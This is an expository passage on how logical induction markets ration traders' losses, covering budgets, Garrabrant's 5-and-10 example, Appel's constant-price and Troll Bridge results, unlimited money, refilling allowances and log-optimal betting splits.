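The theorem also shows only that the given prices clear the market, not that the price-setter would choose them. M reverses the copy's order at nearby prices too, so those prices also clear. M can single out the intended price by adding a small order that buys below it, sells above it, and is zero at it. To do this, M must compute the day's prices in advance, which is possible because a market is by definition a computable sequence of prices. But a strategy can mention only finitely many sentences, so M can fix only finitely many prices a day this way.

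### Two sets of prices that M can hold, and an average that it can't

The theorem leaves a lot of room for M to influence prices, since two logical inductors for the same deductive process can disagree forever. In *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, Garrabrant answered a question from Sam Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor.

His example uses an infinite list of sentences, where φₙ is true exactly when the first market's day-n price for it is below 50 cents. The first market's price for φₙ approaches 50 cents as n grows. The second market withstands a larger class of traders, who have time to compute the first market's prices and so find out whether φₙ is true. Its price for φₙ therefore approaches $1 if φₙ is true and $0 if it is false.

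In the average of the two markets, the price of φₙ is close to 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is near 75 cents, sell one whenever it is near 25 cents, and wait for each sentence to settle before trading again. In the long run it makes about 25 cents a round. If $100 covers the trader's limited gains in either of the two markets, an M with that budget could hold that market's prices against the trader indefinitely, but it could hold the average for only about 400 rounds.

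### A wrong belief that costs nothing

In the cases so far, a trader that defends a wrong price has eventually lost money. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a wrong belief that a rich trader can sustain without losing money.

In the example, a program chooses each day between a 5 and a 10. The 5 gives it a utility (a score for the outcome) of 0.5, and the 10 gives it 1. A logical inductor estimates the expected utility of each choice, given that the program makes that choice. The program takes the 5 if the 5 has the higher expected utility, and the 10 otherwise.

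Suppose one trader in the logical inductor starts with most of the money, which the existence proof allows because it works for many choices of weights. This trader spends its money keeping the expected utility at about 0.5 if the program takes the 5, and about 0 if it takes the 10. The program then takes the 5. The first belief is right and the second is badly wrong, but the second is never tested because the program never takes the 10.

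The trader holds the wrong belief with conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition turns out false. Eisenstat points out in a reply that ordinary shares are enough to build them. To keep things simple, suppose that the only question is whether the 10 would bring a utility of 1 or 0. The market's conditional probability of 1 is then

q = price of "takes the 10 and gets 1" / price of "takes the 10".

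Say the two prices are 0.02 cents and 2 cents, so q is 1%. To resist anyone trying to raise q, the trader sells one share of the first sentence and buys 0.01 of a share of the second. The sale brings in 0.02 cents and the purchase costs 0.02 cents. There are three possible outcomes:

| What happens | Trader's result |
|---|---|
| The program takes the 5 | $0 |
| It takes the 10 and gets 1 | −$0.99 |
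| It takes the 10 and gets 0 | +$0.01 |

Taking the 10 would always bring a utility of 1, so the trader would lose 99 cents on each contract if the program ever took the 10. But the low price leads the program to take the 5, so both sentences are false and the trader loses nothing. The next day the trader has all its money and can do the same again. A trader who knows the truth would gain nothing by buying these contracts, so nobody exploits the market.

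The trader still has to cover the 99 cents until the deductive process settles what the program did, because until then a world where the program took the 10 may be plausible. If the process took longer and longer to settle each day's result, the unsettled contracts would pile up and use up the budget. Garrabrant therefore assumes that the process works out each day's choice and utility by the next day. If it doesn't, the trader can use the trick only on days spaced far enough apart.

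The example depends on the market not enforcing simple logic exactly. If the process has already released "if the program takes the 10, it gets 1", the two sentences have the same value in every plausible world, so q should be 100%. Trading may not bring q to 100%, because when both prices are tiny, traders can earn almost nothing per share from the gap between them. Eisenstat suggests changing the logical inductor so that its prices always follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and proven sentences always have probability 1. He says this would solve the problem of the 5 and the 10, but he sees that problem as more of an illustration, because it doesn't require the program to generalize from patterns. The real aim is to handle decisions where the program lacks the computing power to prove what each choice would lead to.

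Another reader proposed giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each choice above some minimum. Eisenstat doubted that this would help, because the contracts are void whenever the program doesn't take the 10, however high the market probability of that choice was. The rich trader loses money only if the program sometimes takes the 10.

The program could take any choice whose probability has fallen below some small number ε. If a trader held one contract each time, $1,000 would then last it about 1,010 days on which the program took such a choice. Garrabrant reports that a program with this rule learns to take the 10, except on a fraction of days no larger than ε. He objects that a program facing many decisions would sometimes do something disastrous just to explore.

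It is hard to say whether a rich hostile trader is a realistic worry. Eisenstat defends the example as a kind of worst-case analysis, since nobody can follow the market's behavior in enough detail to know which traders will end up with the money.

### Prices that no budget can hold

Alex Appel shows in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that no budget is enough for M to keep prices constant forever, even though a trader who resells its shares at an unchanged price gets back exactly what it paid.

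Appel's argument uses a tree of sentences that the deductive process never settles. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, one for each possible choice of the first m digits of an unknown infinite string of 0s and 1s, so exactly one sentence on each level is true. The prices on a level must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the market by buying or selling the whole level. At least one sentence on level m therefore costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

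Each day the trader sells whatever it holds and spends up to $1 on the next sentence in the tree. Since prices are constant, it always gets its money back, and its net worth never falls below −$1. On level 10, it eventually reaches a sentence that costs less than a tenth of a cent per share. It buys at least 1,024 shares for at most $1. If that sentence is true, the trader is up at least $1,023. Its possible winnings roughly double with each level, so it exploits the market.

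An M on the other side of these trades never loses cash, since it buys back every share at the price it sold it for. But while the shares are out, it has to be able to cover its loss in the worst plausible world. An M with a million dollars can't do so on level 20, where selling 1,048,576 shares for a total of $1 could cost it $1,048,575. The possible loss here grows without limit, whereas in Garrabrant's example it stays the same each day, so a fixed budget can cover it forever.

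For ordinary arithmetic, Appel builds the tree from statements about which axiom systems are consistent. A reply points out that some of these statements imply others, so not every branch is possible, and suggests using self-referential sentences instead.

The result has a strange consequence. A logical inductor's prices converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices obey all the laws of probability. But a market that posted those limiting prices every day would be constant, and so exploitable. (Strictly, the limit of a logical inductor for arithmetic isn't a market, because no program can compute it, but the definition of exploitation applies to it all the same.)

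Appel concludes that the criterion may be too strong and considers two ways to weaken it. One is to count a trader's winnings only if they are unlimited across a set of worlds with positive probability. The other is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity, since in the example it is −$1 in the relevant world on most days and only occasionally shoots up.

A trader could probably still exploit constant prices after the second change. In the reply's sketch, a trader buys φ₁, then "φ₁ and φ₂", then "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", and so on, picking each new sentence so that a share of the nth combination costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth purchase, so it gets at least one share each time and spends less than $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, its net worth grows without limit and never drops back.

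Replying to a reader who was troubled by Appel's result, Abram Demski called it puzzling but far from damning. He described unpublished work, with most of the proof by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices. As he remembered the theorem, an algorithm that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. Constant prices could then meet the weaker criterion only if someone had tailored them to one particular process, which amounts to knowing the answers beforehand. He cautioned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and later said he had not written it up.

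## What happens if losses are rationed in another way?

The budgeting procedure caps a trader's loss in the worst plausible world and permanently stops the trader's copy once the original has lost that much. A rule could instead limit the shares or cash in each order, refill a trader's money after it runs out, or set no limit at all.

### Unlimited money

Donald Hobson asked on an online forum whether logical induction needs a deductive process. He suggested giving unlimited money to a few simple programs that bet on the axioms, so that their bets would replace the proofs. Mark Xu replied that the algorithm would stop working. The fixed-point theorem used to set the prices needs a compact space (roughly, one that is closed and bounded), and unlimited money makes the space unbounded.

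Which step fails depends on what "unlimited" means. If a trader can lose any amount over time but each day's order is finite, the price-setter still works. Every price lies between 0 and 1, so the possible price lists form the same closed and bounded cube however rich the traders are. The accounting fails, as it does with the plain sum of traders, because the combined trader's losses have no limit.

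If a single order can be infinite, the proof fails. Brouwer's theorem needs a continuous adjustment rule, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded cube has a largest value, so the rule can't allow an order that grows without limit as the price approaches some value. Kakutani's theorem allows a set of trades at one price, but it doesn't fix the proof, because those trades must also lie in a closed, bounded set.

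A limit on money alone wouldn't provide that set either, since $1 buys a thousand shares at a tenth of a cent and a million at a ten-thousandth of a cent. In the 2016 algorithm, order sizes are bounded because each strategy is a formula with a largest possible order, which the budgeting procedure can only reduce.

Hobson's idea still has something to it. Suppose a program tries to hold the price of "1+1=2" near $1 by ordering M × (1 − p) shares at price p. Against it stands a seller who orders far more than it can afford and has $1 to lose, so it sells 1/(1 − p) shares. The two orders balance when

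(1 − p)² = 1/M.

If M is 10,000, the price is 99 cents and the program buys 100 shares for $99. If M is 1,000,000, the price is 99.9 cents and the program pays $999. The closer the price gets to $1, the more money the program has to risk in the worlds where 1+1 isn't 2. A deductive process removes those worlds, which gets the same result without risking any money. Xu guessed that rich programs could roughly replace the process, but only as an infinite family with ever more money, because each program's orders have to be continuous. Similarly, in Demski's market sketch, a rich enough trader can fix a price from inside the market, so he treats outside evidence as a model of such a trader.

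Hobson also asked what would happen if the axioms contradicted each other. Suppose that at price p, one program buys M × (1 − p) shares of φ and another sells N × p shares. Their orders balance at a price of M/(M + N), which is 50 cents if M equals N and 75 cents if M is three times N. Only the ratio of M to N matters, and if both are infinite, that ratio has no meaning. Xu answered that the market would either have no price at which trading stops or accept any price.

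### Limits on cash and on daily stakes

In Demski's sketch, a trader can't spend more cash than it has, and it must keep $1 in hand for every share it sells short. This stops a trader with $1 left from buying a million shares of a proven sentence. It also shrinks harmless trades, such as the earlier purchase of 100 shares each of φ and "not φ" at 45 cents. With $1, the trader can afford only 1.11 of each, for a gain of 11 cents instead of $10.

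The money then stays tied up until the trader can turn the shares back into cash. According to Demski, an earlier draft of logical induction let traders exchange a share of a sentence and a share of its negation for $1. With this option, the trader's money grows by 11% a day, turning $1 into more than $100 in 44 days. Under the cash rule, a trader is never shut out for good as long as it holds something it can sell. However, Demski leaves parts of his market undefined and doesn't prove a counterpart of the 2016 theorem for it.

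The oracle-based variant of logical induction limits the stake instead, to $1 a day. A trader stakes its dollar on a statement, and if the market gives the statement probability q, the trader gets back 1/q dollars if it is true and nothing otherwise. The proofs are in a companion post, *oracle induction proofs*. The oracle supplies only approximate probabilities, so the budget check can be slightly wrong, and a copy with budget b can fall to −b − 1/4. The losses of all the copies together are then at most

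1/2 × 1.25 + 1/4 × 2.25 + 1/8 × 3.25 + … = $2.25,

in place of the $2 in the 2016 construction. A trader that never loses more than b needs a budget of b + 3 to be sure that the check leaves it alone. With these changes the argument goes through, and no trader of this kind exploits the market.

### A limit on each trade

Alex Appel proposed a limit on shares in the forum post that pointed out the loophole. A copy with budget b may trade, on any one day, at most

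b + (the trader's lowest plausible net worth) shares,

and the rule scales down anything larger. A trade of s shares can't lose more than $s, so an order within the limit can't take the trader below −b. The budgeting procedure of Garrabrant and colleagues compares losses with money left in each world separately, whereas this limit ignores what the trade would do in any particular world. A trader is still shut out for good once its net worth reaches −b.

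Suppose that "1+1=2" has been proven, its price is 90 cents, and a trader has $1 left to lose:

| What the rule limits | Most shares the trader can buy | Gain that day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the worst plausible world | no limit | 10 cents a share |
| Cash spent, or a $1 daily stake | 1.11 | 11 cents |
| Shares traded | 1 | 10 cents |

Appel concedes that a market built on his rule is not a logical inductor. The market is guaranteed to resist exploitation only by traders whose daily orders stay below their lowest plausible net worth plus some constant. Other traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences whose prices haven't quite reached $1.

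For example, suppose the price of a proven sentence is 2⁻ⁿ dollars below $1 on day n. A trader who buys 2ⁿ shares on day n makes $1 a day at no risk. The order can be written in n + 1 binary digits, so the trader is efficiently computable. A trader who starts with $1 and always buys as many shares as it has dollars multiplies its money by 1 + 2⁻ⁿ on day n, and never has more than about $2.38. If the price were 1/n dollars below $1 instead, the same trader would have n + 1 dollars after n days, and would exploit the market. So Appel's rule still forces the price of a proven sentence towards $1, but the price may approach it more slowly than a logical inductor's could.

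He nevertheless claims that every good property proved in the 2016 paper still holds, because the traders in those proofs already keep their trades small as a side effect of avoiding unlimited debt. He says the traders for a few of the later theorems need small changes so that they trade at most one share a day. He argues this briefly and doesn't rework each proof.

The million-share orders in his own argument against constant prices far exceed the limit. But the trader in the reply, which spends less than $1 in total, seems to fit within it if it buys only one share of each combined sentence and spreads out its sales. Constant prices would then probably remain exploitable.

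### The Troll Bridge problem

Appel designed the limit for a puzzle about an agent that trusts proofs. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. A troll may blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, but only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version for an agent that learns by repetition, the bad reasons are that the agent crossed as a random experiment or its axioms are inconsistent.

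Crossing by choice is therefore safe if the axioms are consistent, and an agent that tries it should learn to cross. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to this. According to an article in Inference, if a theory of arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can prove A itself.

Let A be "crossing is worth −10".

1. Suppose A has a proof. The agent believes what it has proved, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
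2. It would then cross only as an experiment, or because its axioms were inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so A is true.

These steps prove that if A is provable, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, A is provable. Demski says that an agent guided by a logical inductor may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices this proof and stops. He omits the proof for that case.

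Step 1 relies on prices following proofs. They do in the 2016 algorithm because of its loophole for proven sentences, but Appel's limit closes that loophole. Appel then adds a rich trader, the enforcer, which bets on crossing. In his version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and an explosion is worth 0. The enforcer starts buying when the market values crossing below 51 cents, and it would spend its whole budget before the value fell to 50.5 cents.

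Anyone who wants to push the value lower has to sell to the enforcer on terms that favor the enforcer. The bets are void on days when the agent stays put. Suppose one crossing in a hundred is an experiment and the enforcer buys one share per crossing at 51 cents. Over 100 crossings, it gains 49 cents 99 times and loses 51 cents once, for a net gain of $48. Appel bounds the number of shares all the other traders together can sell in a day by a constant plus an amount that depends on the enforcer's losses so far. He argues that if the enforcer starts with enough money, it very probably never runs out. A proof of A would then no longer make the agent stay put, so the Löbian argument would fail at step 1.

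Appel assumes that proofs of explosions don't systematically arrive before proofs of safe crossings. He also relies on a version of the "gambler's ruin" result, which says that a gambler facing unfavorable odds eventually goes broke. He is confident that this version holds but doesn't prove it. He calls the construction a hack and expects that a proper solution won't need random experiments.

Appel's limit on shares protects a rich trader whether or not the trader is right. In Garrabrant's example of the 5 and the 10, a rich trader falsely believes that the 10 is worth nothing. Appel argues that under the 2016 rule, another trader could wait for a proof that the 10 pays the promised amount and then place a bet large enough to outweigh the rich trader's. Under his limit, no trader can do this.

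### Budgets when the evidence is random

Kosoy's gamblers bet on what a forecaster will observe next, such as the next digit in a stream, and these observations replace the deductive process. The sequences that begin with everything observed so far serve as that day's plausible worlds. Kosoy limits losses with the same procedure as the 2016 paper. The forecast comes from a theorem related to Kakutani's, which applies because the space of forecasts is compact and the bets are continuous and therefore finite.

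Combining the gamblers takes two conditions. The weights on one gambler's budgets must give a finite average budget, as in the earlier comparison of weights. Kosoy's weights of 1/b³ add up to about 1.20, so after dividing by that total, the average budget is $1.37, compared with $2 for weights that halve. The condition for the whole family of gamblers is that

the sum over k of (weight of gambler k) × (the most gambler k can lose)

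must be finite. With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on for the gamblers, the total loss is at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71.

This second condition doesn't mention budgets, and we can meet it for any family of traders whose possible losses we know in advance by choosing the weights to match. In the earlier example where trader k sells 2ᵏ shares of "1+1=2" on day k, the weights 2⁻ᵏ let the losses accumulate. Weights of 4⁻ᵏ would limit the sellers' total loss to 50 cents, and the price would go to $1 from day 3 on. For an arbitrary list of traders, though, we don't know the losses in advance.

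Randomness is another reason to run copies with every budget at once. Suppose the forecast for each observation stays at 50% while the true chance of a 1 is 60%, and each day a gambler pays 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the observation is 1. The gambler gains on average, but a bad run can take it down by any amount. The chance that it is ever down $5 is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, and the chance that it is ever down $10 is 0.03%. No single budget is certain to be enough, but with probability 1 the gambler's worst loss is finite, so some copy in the mixture has a large enough budget.

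Kosoy's gamblers also ration their bets, placing a new one only when the best and worst possible totals from their earlier bets are at most $1 apart. If a strategy's expected profit is always at least a fixed fraction of the amount at stake, this rule ensures that, with probability 1, the expected profits available against the forecasts add up to a finite total. The forecast in the example therefore can't stay at 50%.

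### Budgets that refill

In all these schemes except the cash rule, a budgeted copy that has used up its budget can never trade again. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give their traders an allowance instead. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options, rather than setting prices, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It consults a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

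Each round is an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose a hypothesis with $10 always promises 90 cents and its option always pays 50 cents. If it keeps winning, it loses 40 cents a round and has 80 cents left after 23 rounds. Since it can't bid more than it has, it then bids 80 cents, gets 50 back, and bids about 50 cents from then on, which is an accurate estimate of what the option pays.

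Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round. Hypothesis i gets, for example,

1 / (n × i²) dollars in round n.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, but the combined allowance of all hypotheses must average out to zero per round in the long run.

The first requirement means that no hypothesis is shut out forever. Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often but wins only finitely many auctions. After its last win it pays nothing more, so its wealth only grows and eventually exceeds $1. No promise is above 1, so from then on the hypothesis bids the full amount it promises. The next time it promises more than the agent's estimate, it must win, because that estimate is the highest bid. This contradicts the assumption that it had already won for the last time.

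A hypothesis can take extremely long to reach $1 from allowances alone. Hypothesis 2 gets there in round 31, hypothesis 3 in round 4,550, and hypothesis 10 after about 10⁴³ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies both requirements and gets hypothesis 10 to $1 in about 2,600 rounds, but the possible error is larger.

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never goes negative. The total by which the agent overestimates its rewards therefore can't exceed the total allowance. After 10,000 rounds, the average overestimate is at most 0.16 cents a round with the first allowance and 3.3 cents with the second.

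The exploitation criterion has no place for this. In its stead, Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent:

- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it infinitely often, and the hypothesis's rewards in those tests must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

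The agent must therefore eventually accept any hypothesis whose total shortfall is bounded, much as a trader with bounded losses can't go on winning against a logical inductor forever. In the example of the 5 and the 10, the hypothesis "take the 10, which is worth 1" is always correct, so the agent can estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since its estimates must match its rewards on average, it takes the 10 on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A rival hypothesis with a large budget can delay this but not prevent it, because no bid can exceed 1 and the rival loses 50 cents each time it bids 1 to make the agent take the 5.

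Allowances wouldn't work in a logical induction market. In the earlier example, a buyer orders one share of "1+1=2" a day, with weight 1/2, and a seller offers four, with weight 1/4. If the seller may lose up to 1/n dollars on day n, the orders balance when the seller sells two shares at a price 1/(2n) dollars below $1. The price still approaches $1, but the buyer's total gain is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. This is still exploitation, even though the gain is only $7.20 after a million days. Oesterheld and colleagues can allow such losses because their criterion concerns the average per round.

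### Splitting money over countably many bets

Even with a fixed limit on total loss, how the money is divided determines how fast the winnings grow. *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) studies this for statistical tests that can stop at any time. A test of level α has at most probability α of ever rejecting a true hypothesis. We can treat it as a bet that pays one dollar only if the test rejects, at a fair price of α dollars.

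One dollar can be divided among tests of level 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where test k returns 2ᵏ times its stake if it rejects the hypothesis. One division stakes 2⁻ᵏ dollars on test k, so each rejection pays $1. Another stakes 6/(π²k²) dollars, which is 61 cents on the first test, 15 cents on the second and 6.8 cents on the third. If the first 20 tests all reject the hypothesis, the first division pays $20 in total and the second pays about $3,615.

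For good tests, the time to reach level 2⁻ᵏ is roughly proportional to k. The halving division's winnings therefore grow linearly, while the other division's grow exponentially. Ram and Ramdas show that this exponential rate is the fastest any such division can reach. Each division can lose at most $1.

In the budget mixture, by contrast, a copy with budget b can lose b times its weight, so the comparable quantity is b × w(b). For Kosoy's weights this is 1/b², which gives the same proportions as the faster division. For the 2016 weights it is b/2ᵇ, which falls almost as steeply as the slower division. The exploitation criterion does not depend on speed, so both sets of weights satisfy the theorem.
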